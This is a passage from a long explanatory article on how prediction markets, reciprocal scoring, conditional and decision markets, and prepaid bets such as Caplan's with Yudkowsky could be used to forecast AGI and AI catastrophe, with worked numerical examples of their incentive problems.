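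ication results, so the case is weak evidence about markets whose traders know from the start that the actual outcome will never be used.

### Predicting another team's forecast

Reciprocal scoring applies the same idea without a market. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into separate teams and reward each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if the teams expect one another to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for long-range questions.

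In Karger and Monrad's model, forecasters care about both the truth and the prize, and each has an unbiased but imprecise signal. A forecaster's best guess at the truth is therefore also their best guess at what the others will say, so reporting it satisfies both motives. A larger prize encourages more research.

This fails if a forecaster expects the other team to be biased or to lack some piece of information. Karger and colleagues address bias by recruiting people with strong records, and missing information by using large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. To discourage laziness and collusion, they suggest making forecasters explain their reasoning and keeping team membership anonymous. For AGI, recruiting people with strong records is the weakest of these safeguards, because a good record on questions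 that resolve within months doesn't rule out a shared bias about the next ten years.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid cases, less than a month ahead. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and another group prizes for matching a panel of top forecasters (reciprocal scoring), while a control group had no incentive to be accurate. On a standardised scale where lower is better, the median errors were −0.53 for accuracy prizes, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the control group. The first two were statistically indistinguishable. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, reciprocal scoring was slightly but significantly worse than accuracy prizes.

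They then had two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimate how 13 policies would affect American Covid deaths. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but they underestimated total deaths. Their pooled median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was about 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and the count had reached 317,000 by late September. In a survey afterwards, 12 of 19 respondents said they had always reported their exact beliefs.

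### Manipulating the price on the reading date

Holders of a later-forecast contract have a reason to raise the price at which it will settle. Suppose a trader owns 10,000 of these contracts, and the market that will settle them has an automated market maker with b at $10,000 and a price of 30 cents. Buying enough contracts in that market to raise the price to 35 cents costs $741. If the right probability is 30%, those purchases are worth $685 on average, so the trader expects to lose $56 on them before interest, while the 10,000 later-forecast contracts pay $500 more.

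People who hold the other side lose that $500, so they have a reason to push the price back by buying underpriced NO contracts. But they need time to react, and if the exchange reads the price at a single announced moment, a manipulator can trade just before it. The exchange could instead choose the moment at random or average the price over several weeks.

Averaging prices may not be enough to remove the effect of manipulation in a quiet market. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) took 817 Manifold markets and raised the price by five points in some, lowered it by five in others and left the rest alone. The 10-point gap between the first two groups was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. An average over the first 30 days would have kept roughly three-quarters of the original push. Each push cost at most M200, or $2 at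 the time.

Rasooly and Rozzi found that prices recovered more fully in markets with more traders, and in those whose question also appeared on Metaculus. They excluded markets that wouldn't resolve by the end of 2025 because such markets are less typical of other platforms, but noted that very long ones may be relatively easy to manipulate. Nobody in their experiment owned contracts whose payout depended on the market price on a particular date. Such contracts would give some people a reason to undo the manipulation and others a reason to repeat it.

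Settling a contract on a Metaculus forecast instead of a market price removes the financial cost of manipulation, since forecasters stake no money. A manipulator would need enough forecasters to move the combined forecast, but Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so a group that acted just before the date used for settlement would have extra influence.

Traders' expectations can also sustain a price without a manipulator. If everyone expects next year's price to be 70 cents, paying nearly 70 cents now is reasonable even for someone who thinks AGI is unlikely. Unlike a market that settles only on its own later prices, a chain that ends with a contract on AGI itself gives earlier traders a reason to expect a sensible price, because whoever overpays for the last contract loses money on average.

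A forecast can also change the event it predicts. Redwood Research imagines AI companies asking a forecasting system whether their competitors will release new models cautiously. The system predicts a race, each company speeds up to avoid falling behind, and the prediction comes true. A widely followed market price on AGI's arrival could have the same effect, however the contracts settle. Contracts settled on later forecasts might add to the problem by paying traders within a year for producing a price that frightens companies into racing.

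### Bets on future AGI forecasts

Manifold users have already tried simple contracts that settle on later forecasts. One answer in a market about 2026 paid if Metaculus's estimated date for AGI fell before 2030 at any point that year. The estimate on December 24, 2025 was May 2033. Another answer paid a percentage equal to the market creator's year-end P(doom), slang for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe.

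The Metaculus answer had the threshold problem, and "at any point" made it worse because a brief jump in the forecast would be enough. Applying the same wording to a price can make a contract worth much more than the forecast behind it. An unbiased AGI price that starts at 30 cents can have up to a 50% chance of touching 60 cents before it settles, because AGI would arrive in 60% of those cases, and 60% of 50% is 30%. A contract that paid $1 if the price touched 60 cents could then be worth 50 cents, although the chance of AGI was 30%.

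Other markets settle on what people later say about whether AGI had arrived. Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?* repeats a poll every January until more than half the respondents say that AGI existed in the previous year. The creator wanted the definition to be whatever people come to mean by the word. The market depends on someone running the polls, and a trader had to ask whether it was time for the 2024 poll because the creator was on hiatus.

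Another Manifold market, on whether superintelligence will follow AGI within six months, relies on monthly polls of the site's users. When it opened, a third of respondents already believed that a weak form of AGI existed, and the creator's trendline projected a consensus in February 2025. These polls avoid arguments about test design, but traders may vote for the answer that pays them.

### When a nearer event is good evidence

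A proxy contract can settle on a benchmark score, a company's revenue or the price of computing power. A proxy outcome is informative when it is much more likely if AGI arrives by the deadline than if it doesn't. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the odds of AGI by it gives the new odds.

Suppose the chance of AGI within five years is 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, and the proxy is a high benchmark score by the end of next year. Suppose also that the score is 90% likely to be reached if AGI arrives by the deadline and 45% likely if it doesn't. Reaching the score then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which doubles the odds of AGI to 6 to 7, or 46%. Missing it has a likelihood ratio of 10 to 55, which lowers the chance of AGI to 7%.

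| Proxy | Chance if AGI arrives in time | Chance if it doesn't | Chance of AGI after a hit | Chance of AGI after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate score | 90% | 45% | 46% | 7% |
| Easy score | 95% | 85% | 32% | 13% |
| Very hard score | 40% | 4% | 81% | 21% |

A trader can also learn from the proxy's price before the proxy settles. Ignoring interest, the moderate proxy should cost 58.5 cents. Suppose its price rises to 70 cents, while the chance of AGI if the proxy event happens and the chance if it doesn't both stay the same. The overall chance of AGI then rises only from 30% to 34.5%. The trader needs those two conditional chances to calculate this and can't get them from the proxy's price, although a conditional market might supply them.

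A proxy can become less informative about AGI once people care about it. If developers train their systems specifically for the benchmark, the chance of a high score without AGI might rise from 45% to 80%. A high score would then raise the chance of AGI only to 33%.

### Scores, revenue and computing prices

The Turing test, a famous proxy for AGI, turned out to be easier to pass than many people expected. In 2025, a trader in Manifold's market on AGI before 2026 posted a study in which participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, told to act human, as the real person 73% of the time. The market still gave AGI only a 5% chance. Other traders wanted a longer test with expert judges, but one argued that such a test would soon consist of trick questions that many humans would also fail.

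Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* uses a score built from ten equally weighted mental abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%, and the contract requires more than 95%. In December 2025, its 11 traders gave 2030 a 44% chance. Because the score is an average, a system with full marks in nine abilities would qualify with barely more than half marks in the tenth. If the tenth were the ability to learn from experience, many people wouldn't call the system AGI.

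Revenue is harder to fake than a test score, but it is a less direct measure of AI capability. A company could earn a lot from a useful product that falls well short of AGI, or build AGI and keep it for internal use. AI revenue can also be hard to separate from a company's other income. In a Manifold market on the predictions of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, a trader asked what would happen if the leading AI company were a division of a larger firm. The creator planned to count the revenue attributed to its AI services, which in Google's case would include Gemini subscriptions, so traders would be betting partly on how Google divides up its accounts.

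*Kalshi's CEO is racing to build a futures market* (Roberts, 2026) describes contracts on the cost of renting AI chips, which Kalshi settles using data from a company called Ornn. On August 6, 2026, it cost 30 cents to buy a contract that would pay out if the average rental price of Nvidia's H200 chip exceeded $5 an hour that month. Trading in Kalshi's chip contracts had reached $4.4 million by late July, counted at face value, compared with $285,000 on Polymarket.

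Contracts on the rental price of H200 chips settle within weeks, but their outcomes are poor evidence about AGI. The price could rise because AI systems have become much more useful or because a factory has fallen behind, and it could fall because demand has collapsed or because better chips have made the H200 obsolete. Suppose the price has a 35% chance of exceeding $5 if AGI arrives within five years and a 28% chance if it doesn't. Seeing it exceed $5 would then raise a 30% estimate of AGI within five years to only 35%.

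They weren't very accurate about chip prices either. Roberts cites the research firm Allium's finding that the contracts typically missed the final price by about 10% two days before closing. Kalshi built them to help companies hedge against changing costs, and it also publishes curves of expected prices up to a year ahead. Two larger exchange companies, CME and Intercontinental, announced similar plans in May 2026, so these markets may become deeper, but that wouldn't make the H200's rental price a better sign of AGI.

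### Settling one AGI market on another

A user called dreev proposed that Manifold's orphaned AGI markets resolve the same way as *AGI When?*, a market based on a Turing test. Traders objected that the orphaned markets' original description required a system to "learn quickly, and learn from experience", which a Turing test might not measure. One trader had bet on these markets because they didn't depend on that test.

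dreev disclosed a large bet on NO and argued that passing a long, expert Turing test was necessary for AGI, though perhaps not sufficient. If that is right, a failure to pass rules out AGI, but a pass doesn't establish it. dreev preferred to define AGI as a system that could do any remote worker's job. Some traders liked this definition, while others thought a system could do such work without learning as a person does.

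In November 2025, a moderator adopted a one-sided rule for Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?*. If a baseline AGI market resolves NO, this one also resolves NO. If the baseline resolves YES, moderators look more closely before deciding. The rule makes a NO easy to settle and avoids resolving YES automatically for a system that meets only the baseline's criteria. YES holders depend on the moderators' judgement, and they can lose if the baseline market misses a system that fits this market's original description. In May 2026, the market had 309 traders and a price of 3%.

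## Conditional markets on AGI, its risks and policy

A proxy for AGI is useful only to someone who knows how likely AGI would be if the proxy event happened and if it didn't. Conditional markets can estimate both probabilities. They can also address questions that matter more to governments, such as how likely a catastrophe would be if AGI came soon, and whether a treaty would reduce that risk.

### Refunds and split dollars

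The usual design adds a refund clause to a binary contract. For example, a contract might pay $1 if AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years of AGI's arrival, on condition that AGI arrives by the end of 2030. If AGI arrives in time, the contract works like any other. Otherwise, all traders get back what they paid, so someone who bought YES for 15 cents gets 15 cents back.

*Conditional Markets*, a set of slides by Hanson from 2002, describes splitting a dollar into tokens that pay under different conditions. Hanson's example used troop movements and war. Applied to AGI, the exchange would take a dollar and issue two tokens, an AGI dollar that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2030 and a no-AGI dollar that pays $1 if it doesn't. The holder of an AGI dollar could then split it again, into one token that pays if a catastrophe follows and one that pays if none does.

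| Token | Price |
|---|---|
| AGI by 2030, then a catastrophe | 3 cents |
| AGI by 2030, no catastrophe | 17 cents |
| No AGI by 2030 | 80 cents |

At these prices, AGI arrives by 2030 in 20 futures out of 100, and a catastrophe follows in three of those 20. The conditional price is therefore

P(catastrophe | AGI) = P(AGI and catastrophe) ÷ P(AGI) = 3 ÷ 20 = 15%.

Dividing by a small number magnifies errors. If the catastrophe token cost 4 cents instead of 3 and the AGI dollar still cost 20 cents, the conditional chance would be 20% instead of 15%.

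Split dollars can reproduce the refund contract exactly. A trader splits $15 into 15 AGI dollars and 15 no-AGI dollars, then swaps the AGI dollars, worth $3 in total, for 100 catastrophe tokens. The no-AGI dollars return the $15 if AGI doesn't arrive. If it does, the tokens pay $100 in total if a catastrophe follows and nothing otherwise.

The designs differ when a trader wants to cash out before the condition is settled. Manifold's *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025), a post by the user Bolton Bailey, gives the example of a trader who buys shares for €50, sells them for €75 and withdraws the money. If the condition then fails, the market has to undo both trades, but the trader has already taken the €25 profit. A market with refunds must therefore hold profits until it is clear whether the condition has come true, which for this contract could mean the end of 2030.

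Under the other design, suppose the conditional price doubles to 30 cents and the trader sells the 100 catastrophe tokens for 30 AGI dollars. The trader combines 15 of these with the 15 no-AGI dollars to recover $15 in cash, and has 15 AGI dollars left. If AGI by 2030 still has a price of 20 cents, the trader can sell them at once, but for only $3, a fifth of their face value, because they pay out only if AGI arrives by then.

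### Four refunds in five

The reward for being right shrinks by the same factor of five. Suppose a trader puts the chance of catastrophe at 18% if AGI arrives, and buys 100 refundable YES contracts for a total of $15. If AGI were certain to arrive in time, the expected profit would be $3, or 20%. But AGI has only a 20% chance of arriving in time, so the trade has an 80% chance of ending in a refund, and the expected profit is 60 cents, or 4%. The same $15 would earn $3.25 over five years in a bank account paying 4% a year.

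The no-trade band becomes enormous. The table assumes that refunds and payouts both come after five years and that the exchange pays no interest.

| Chance of AGI by 2030 | Belief needed to buy YES at 15 cents | YES price at which someone sure there'd be no catastrophe buys NO |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 18% | 18 cents |
| 50% | 21% | 30 cents |
| 20% | 31% | 52 cents |
| 5% | 80% | 81 cents |

In the third row, NO costs 48 cents when YES costs 52. The buyer of NO has an 80% chance of getting the 48 cents back and a 20% chance of receiving $1, for an average of 58 cents, which is worth 48 cents today. If YES costs less than 52 cents, even someone who thinks a catastrophe impossible would do better with a deposit than with NO. A conditional price of 50% on AI catastrophe could therefore persist in a market where every profit-seeking trader thought the risk was zero.

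Paying interest on every stake, including refunded ones, would close this band if the rate matched the trader's own discount rate. But beyond that interest, the trader would still expect to earn 60 cents instead of $3, so research that paid for itself in an ordinary market would need a stake five times as large to do so here.

With split dollars, the trader can instead sell the 15 no-AGI dollars for $12 and leave only $3 in the market. The catastrophe tokens should pay $3.60 on average, so the expected profit is 20% again. However, the trader now loses the $3 if AGI comes late, and the buyer has to hold the no-AGI dollars until the end of 2030. A buyer who discounts five years at 4% would pay only 66 cents for each. The trader would then recover $9.86 and have $5.14 locked in tokens with an expected payout of $3.60. Splitting dollars lets traders shift the wait to the people who mind it least,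 but those people still need a discount for waiting.

### One pool for many conditions

A trader with opinions about several conditions can save more. Suppose nine markets cover catastrophe, each conditional on AGI arriving in a different year, and YES costs 15 cents in all of them. One YES contract in each costs $1.35 in total. AGI can first arrive in only one year, so the trader will get refunds on at least eight of the nine trades, worth at least $1.20. Hanson and colleagues use a similar example with nine conditions to show why a market should release that money immediately.

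A combinatorial market does this for bets on any combination of its questions, with one set of probabilities and one account per trader. A worked example in Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015), in *SciCast*, involves bets on opposite conditions. For illustration, suppose a logarithmic market maker with b set to $1,000 gives catastrophe a 15% chance whether or not governments sign an AI treaty. A trader raises the chance without a treaty to 30%, risking $194, and lowers the chance with a treaty to 5%, risking $1,099. Two separate markets would require $1,293 in total. Only one of the bets can take effect, so a shared account needs only $1,099.

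*Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Laskey, Sun and colleagues, 2018) explains that the logarithmic rule is also the only scoring rule of its kind under which a bet on A given B leaves the probability of B unchanged. Someone who understands AI safety can therefore bet on what would follow AGI without also betting on when it will arrive.

Linking many questions in one market takes a lot of computation. Thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible combinations of answers, and the market maker has to calculate each trader's worst case across all of them. Laskey and colleagues store the probabilities in a Bayesian network, which records only the direct links between questions. SciCast let users add links, but required larger bets for links that needed more computing. When a trader's bets overlapped too much, SciCast treated some of them as unrelated,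 which kept accounts solvent but locked up more money than necessary. The approach worked in live markets with 600 questions and in simulations with more than 10,000.

DAGGRE and SciCast, the government-funded markets described earlier, put this into practice. According to *See Our Combo Markets*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, DAGGRE users could assume an answer to one question and see every other estimate change to match. SciCast had attracted more than 10,000 users by January 2015. They made about 200 forecasts a day on about 800 questions, so the average question received one every four days. Trading was thin for a site whose questions could form almost 640,000 conditional pairs, though the market maker could quote all the pairs that its network covered. Activity spiked dramatically when users received small payments for it, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect.

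Neither DAGGRE nor SciCast provides much evidence that linking questions makes forecasts more accurate. Berea, Maxwell and Twardy's *Improving Forecasting Accuracy Using Bayesian Network Decomposition in Prediction Markets* reports that DAGGRE substantially beat a simple pooling of forecasts in its first year, but that result came from its ordinary market, which didn't link questions. The best support is from laboratory experiments, which Hanson says have confirmed that combinatorial markets are feasible and accurate. SciCast lost its main funding and was on hiatus by January 2016, according to Wikipedia's *SciCast*. A market on what follows AGI would have needed to stay open for many more years.

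### Why a treaty can look dangerous

Even a perfectly accurate conditional price may mislead someone who wants to know what a policy would do. Suppose governments are more likely to sign an AI treaty if they see severe warning signs, and the treaty reduces the risk of catastrophe however severe the signs are.

| | Severe warnings (30% chance) | Mild warnings (70% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a treaty | 60% | 10% |
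| Chance of catastrophe with a treaty | 20% | 2% |
| Chance of catastrophe without one | 30% | 5% |

Signing a treaty whether or not there were severe warnings would cut the risk of catastrophe from 12.5% to 7.4%. But a treaty has a 25% chance of being signed overall, and most treaties follow severe warnings, so the correct conditional prices are a 15% chance of catastrophe with a treaty and 9% without. A minister who compared these prices would wrongly conclude that the treaty was dangerous.

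The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If only cautious governments sign a treaty, and those governments also regulate their laboratories well, the treaty will appear to produce benefits that come from the regulation.

Hanson has argued since 1999 that decision-makers should use conditional prices anyway. A government or company would open one market for each option, all on the outcome it cares about, and compare the prices. Anyone who knew that an option was worse than it looked could profit by betting against it. Hanson calls government by this method "futarchy".

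*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, objects that conditional markets estimate non-causal probabilities and could lead a society to the wrong decision. Dynomight's 2025 essay *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* makes the same objection at length. Conditional prices give the chance of an outcome if we observe a decision, which may differ from the chance if we make it. Comparisons of people with different vitamin D levels have the same weakness. People with high levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer and thinner, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself does little.

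### Two coins

Dynomight uses an example with two coins to argue that letting the market make the decision would not solve this, even though only the prices would then affect the choice. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 if it lands heads, and refund everyone who bet on the other coin.

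Coin A is the better choice, but a contract on coin B is worth more. If B always lands heads, the contract's buyers win. If B always lands tails and other traders discover this, the contract's price will fall, the organisers will flip A, and B's buyers will get their money back. The buyers can lose only if B always lands tails and traders don't find out.

Bolton Bailey tested this with a real market that revealed what kind of coin B was 24 hours before closing. According to Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, traders bid B far above A before the reveal, as Dynomight had predicted. By the close, the prices reflected the coins' actual chances.

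Hanson accepts that the early prices were badly biased but thinks organisers can avoid the problem. It arises only when new information appears after traders set a price and someone then uses that information to decide. He suggests letting insiders trade, so that prices reflect what they know, and announcing when the decision will be made just before it happens. If the timing is uncertain, organisers can hold a market before each possible decision date and include "wait" as an option.

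These remedies are better suited to a company that will decide on Friday whether to release a model than to governments negotiating an AI treaty. Negotiations take years, and governments learn a lot along the way, some of it classified. Market prices would reflect the classified information only if the officials who know most traded on it.

A commenter on Dynomight's essay offers a narrower defence. Traders can safely overpay for an option only while it looks unlikely to win, because a bid that might trigger the decision exposes them to a loss. On this view, prices for unlikely options are unreliable, but the best option may still win. Dynomight asked the commenter what was wrong with the two-coin example. Dynomight also argues separately that no payout formula can fix the incentives. If a market refunds trades whenever the final price is too low, two traders who agree about what will happen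 if the trades stand will pay the same price, even if they disagree completely about what would happen if the trades were refunded.

Refunds also make some manipulation cheap. A company that wanted to stop a licensing law could push down the price of "safe if the law passes". If the law then didn't pass, the company would get its money back, and so would everyone who had bet against the company. *Carroll Mechanisms* cites a related proof by Othman and Sandholm that, in certain decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by causing a worse choice. In his slides, Hanson treats manipulators whose motives are known as less of a problem, since other traders can allow for the expected push.

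### Deciding by chance

Randomising some decisions separates a policy's effects from the reasons for adopting it, as a medical trial does. In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) give every option some chance φ of selection and multiply the payout by 1/φ. If an option has a 5% chance, a contract costing 15 cents pays $20 when the organisers choose that option and the outcome occurs, and nothing otherwise. The average payout in dollars equals the probability the trader gives the outcome if that option is chosen, so honest trading is profitable again, but most traders lose their whole stake.

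The organisers must sometimes choose an option that traders expect to be worse. Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias* suggests a milder version, in which a government randomly rejects about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise have adopted. Hanson expects this to give good estimates of what would happen without a proposal. A commenter asked whether the market would have to be conditional on the random rejection itself.

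The treaty example suggests that it would. If governments randomly abandoned 5% of the treaties they were about to sign, the ordinary price of catastrophe without a treaty would rise only from 9% to 9.2%, because in about 98% of the cases without one, governments would have chosen not to sign. A market that counted only the random rejections would trade at 23%, compared with 15% for treaties that went ahead, correctly showing that signing lowers the risk. But the chance of a random rejection is only 1.25%, so traders would wait years and 79 trades in 80 would be refunded.

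Nobody is likely to abandon an AI treaty at random, although a funder could randomise among hundreds of small safety grants. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes avoiding this randomness by rewarding experts for forecasting observable proxies for an option's consequences. The decision-maker can then always take the option that looks best, provided the proxies are good.

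Another remedy is the later-forecast contract, which Scott Alexander proposes in the January 2026 edition of Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. These contracts pay the price of the conditional markets on the day before the decision. In his example, one party in an election has policies that would add 3 percentage points to economic growth. An oil discovery would both help the economy and favour the other party, so ordinary conditional prices show a difference of only 1.4 points, while the later-forecast contracts show the full 3.

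In the treaty example, everyone would know on the eve of the decision whether the warnings were severe. The contracts would therefore cost 7.4 cents with a treaty and 12.5 cents without, and the difference is the treaty's true effect. They would also pay out on that day, with no refunds. Alexander concedes that information that traders still lack by then could bias the result. The design is also weaker when one option looks almost impossible on the eve of the decision, because traders have little reason to correct its price if nearly every trade on it will be refunded.

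### Conditional questions about AGI

The most systematic set of conditional questions on AI risk comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which interviewed AI experts and skilled forecasters to find nearer-term events that would change their minds about long-term risk. The questions are meant to inform forecasts of whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. In the institute's test with eight forecasters, its questions resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative about that outcome as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

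Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) turned the four most informative indicators into conditional pairs, in which forecasters estimate the chance of the ultimate outcome with and without each event. They stake no money, so they lose only their effort when a branch is annulled. The series runs until July 2100.

Manifold's version, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, had two traders and a volume of M230. Three of its four pairs cover every possibility:

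| Condition | Price if it happens | Price if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an "administrative disempowerment" before 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Someone shuts down an AI system for seeking power before 2050 | 45% | 13% |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030 | 13% | 5% |

In the fourth pair, the estimated chance is 66% after an AI catastrophe with an insufficient response and 4% after one with an adequate response.

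The two prices in each row are far apart, but the three rows are barely consistent with one another. The overall chance of the ultimate outcome is a weighted average of the two prices in each row, so it must lie between them. Only 13% satisfies all three rows, and it would require a shutdown for power-seeking to be practically impossible and the doubling of revenue to be practically certain. A combinatorial market would have ruled out inconsistent prices automatically, but here a trader would have to tie up mana until 2100 to correct them.

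The second row also illustrates the problem of causation. Shutting down a power-seeking system presumably makes people safer, yet the price of disaster is more than three times as high if a shutdown happens, because the shutdown is evidence that such systems exist. Markets on extinction have another problem, which is that nobody would be alive to collect on YES.

None of the four conditions is a treaty or a law. Metaculus instead addressed policy in a two-day workshop, where professional forecasters and subject experts used scenarios and forecasts to assess ways of reducing AI risk.

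Other conditional questions take AGI as the condition. Manifold's *What will be true about the first AGI* had 28 traders and a volume of M1,207 in 2024. It refunds nearly every answer if no publicly available system has passed a demanding Turing test by March 2050. Unusually, traders can also bet on the refund, which they priced at 24%. They put the chance of an American developer at 89%, a Chinese one at 34% and a European one at 32%. These add up to 155%, which makes sense only if joint development is very likely. Six other answers stood at exactly 50%, probably because hardly anyone had traded them. The creator has promised not to resolve answers until AGI arrives, even if they become obvious earlier.

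There is no track record yet for judging conditional prices on these questions. The earliest deadlines in the institute's set fall in 2030, and even if those conditions come true, traders may have to wait until 2100 for the outcome.

Manifold's *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying* has the latest closing date, 2300. Traders bet on whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects smarter-than-human AI to kill everyone, will publicly admit error within 24 months of AI's share of world income overtaking that of human labour. The market refunds traders if everyone dies in those 24 months.

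The market had 22 traders, a price of 46% and a volume of M395, or about M18 per trader. At 4% a year, a guaranteed M1 million in 2300 is worth about M22 today, so nobody has a financial reason to correct the price unless they expect automation much sooner or hope to sell to another trader. If automation comes after Yudkowsky's death, NO wins by default, and the price will have depended more on when AI takes over the economy than on whether he would change his mind.

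## Bets paid in advance and settled as loans

Someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect if they win, however much interest the market pays. In a prepaid bet, the sceptic instead pays the believer now, and the believer repays a larger sum later if the predicted event hasn't happened. The post *Betting on bad futures* defines the repayment as the original money plus interest and a penalty for being wrong. Its author offered such bets to colleagues who feared the world would end that year, and they all declined.

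### Caplan and Yudkowsky

The economist Bryan Caplan announced the best-known prepaid bet on AI in January 2017, after sending Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 (Caplan, 2017). Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that isn't aligned with human aims ends the world before January 1, 2030.

Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the full terms. Caplan wins if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". In theory, he also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world. If Caplan dies, the money goes to his heirs. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir takes on the debt, provided they inherit more than $200. Yudkowsky also asked Caplan to announce that he, Yudkowsky, strongly prefers the world to survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's perfect betting record.

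To see when such a loan pays, let k be the number of dollars the sceptic gets back for each dollar lent, T the number of years, and p the chance of doom. The average repayment is (1 − p)k. A dollar invested elsewhere at an annual return of r would grow to (1 + r)ᵀ. The two are equal when

p = 1 − (1 + r)ᵀ ÷ k.

A sceptic who thinks doom is less likely than this should lend. Because the repayment rises with inflation, r is the return after inflation.

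Caplan waits 13 years to double his $100. Invested elsewhere at 2%, it would have grown to about $129, so the loan is the better investment if he puts the chance of doom below 35%. At 5%, it would have grown to $189, and the threshold falls to 6%.

### Two bets with Greg Colbourn

Greg Colbourn, an investor who campaigns against AI development, has taken the believer's side at least twice on much steeper terms. Vasco Grilo (2024) announced the first of these bets on June 4, 2024, in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Colbourn thought AGI was zero to five years away and about 90% likely to bring doom. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year.

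Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for US consumer price inflation since April 2024. The money goes to Grilo or an organisation he chooses, currently an animal-welfare charity.

Caplan (2026) reports the second bet in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. He paid Colbourn $250 on the same terms as Yudkowsky's, and Colbourn owes him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by January 1, 2030.

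| Bet | Wait | Yearly cost to the believer, after inflation | Break-even chance of doom if r is 2% | Break-even chance if r is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | 13 years | 5.5% | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn | 3.67 years | 21% | 46% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn | Under 4 years | At least 19% | About 46% | About 40% |

Grilo did a version of this calculation before agreeing. He assumed a 5% return on his savings, which are in a global share fund, so he needed to receive at least 60% of the promised repayment. He expected to receive 90% on average and estimated that the bet would add about $8,700 to his donations. Subtracting what the fund would have earned, which he left out, reduces the gain to about $6,600, still a lot for a $10,900 stake.

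### When the chance of doom drops out

The break-even formula applies to a sceptic who would otherwise spend the money now, with r as the return that would make waiting worthwhile. If the sceptic would otherwise leave the money in a fund until 2030, the chance of doom doesn't affect the comparison, because the end of the world would make the fund and the loan equally worthless. The sceptic should then lend whenever k is greater than (1 + r)ᵀ, where r is the fund's return.

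For the 2017 bet, that means lending whenever the fund would earn less than 5.5% a year. Caplan similarly sees it as primarily a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. A saver who put the chance of doom at 50% could have accepted his side of the bet for the same reason, so the loan by itself is weak evidence of how safe Caplan thinks the world is.

Accepting the other side can be just as uninformative. An investor who expected to earn 10% a year after inflation would have expected Caplan's $100 to grow to about $345 by 2030, and so would have been willing to promise to repay $200 even if certain that the world would survive.

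### Why not take out a loan?

A bank also loses its money if the world ends. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Grilo's post, argued that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 four years later. In his view, the market for this bet is the market for four-year personal loans. Similarly, Caplan says he has never met anyone who believes the world will end soon and claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. He thinks such people obviously would if they took their own view seriously.

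The objection is weak for Yudkowsky's bet. If inflation is 2.5%, he pays about 8% a year for an unsecured loan with nothing due for 13 years, which few banks would offer. The objection is stronger for Colbourn's bet. He replied that he couldn't get a bank loan because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, though that rate might rise above 15%. Even at 15%, a €10,000 loan would grow to €16,700 by January 2028, less than the €20,000 plus inflation he owes Grilo.

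Cheap loans have a drawback for someone who expects the world to end, though. Borrowers usually have to start repaying at once, whereas someone who is paid in advance for a bet owes nothing until the deadline. On a four-year loan of $10,000 at 10%, with equal monthly payments, the borrower has already paid back about $9,130 by the end of the third year. If the world ends then, the borrower has gained very little from the loan.

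Cryptocurrency lenders also want collateral worth more than the loan, and they can sell it if its price falls. Stein-Perlman also suggested that people betting on doom could sell half their investments and borrow to restore their exposure to the market. Colbourn answered that a 50% fall could then wipe them out.

His main motive was to show publicly that he took the danger seriously, which a private loan wouldn't have done. He also thought €10,000 would help PauseAI far more in 2024 than €20,000 would in 2028, and he expected his risky investments to more than triple if the world survived. Those reasons make the bet sensible for him, but they also make it hard to infer from the bet how likely he thought catastrophe was. He estimated an even chance of never having to repay, which by itself would have left him with an expected gain of about zero.

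### Getting the money back

The borrower might also default even if the world survives. If the borrower repays with probability s in that case, the average repayment falls to s(1 − p)k. Grilo hardly worries about extinction, so his 40% break-even figure is in effect the risk of default he could tolerate.

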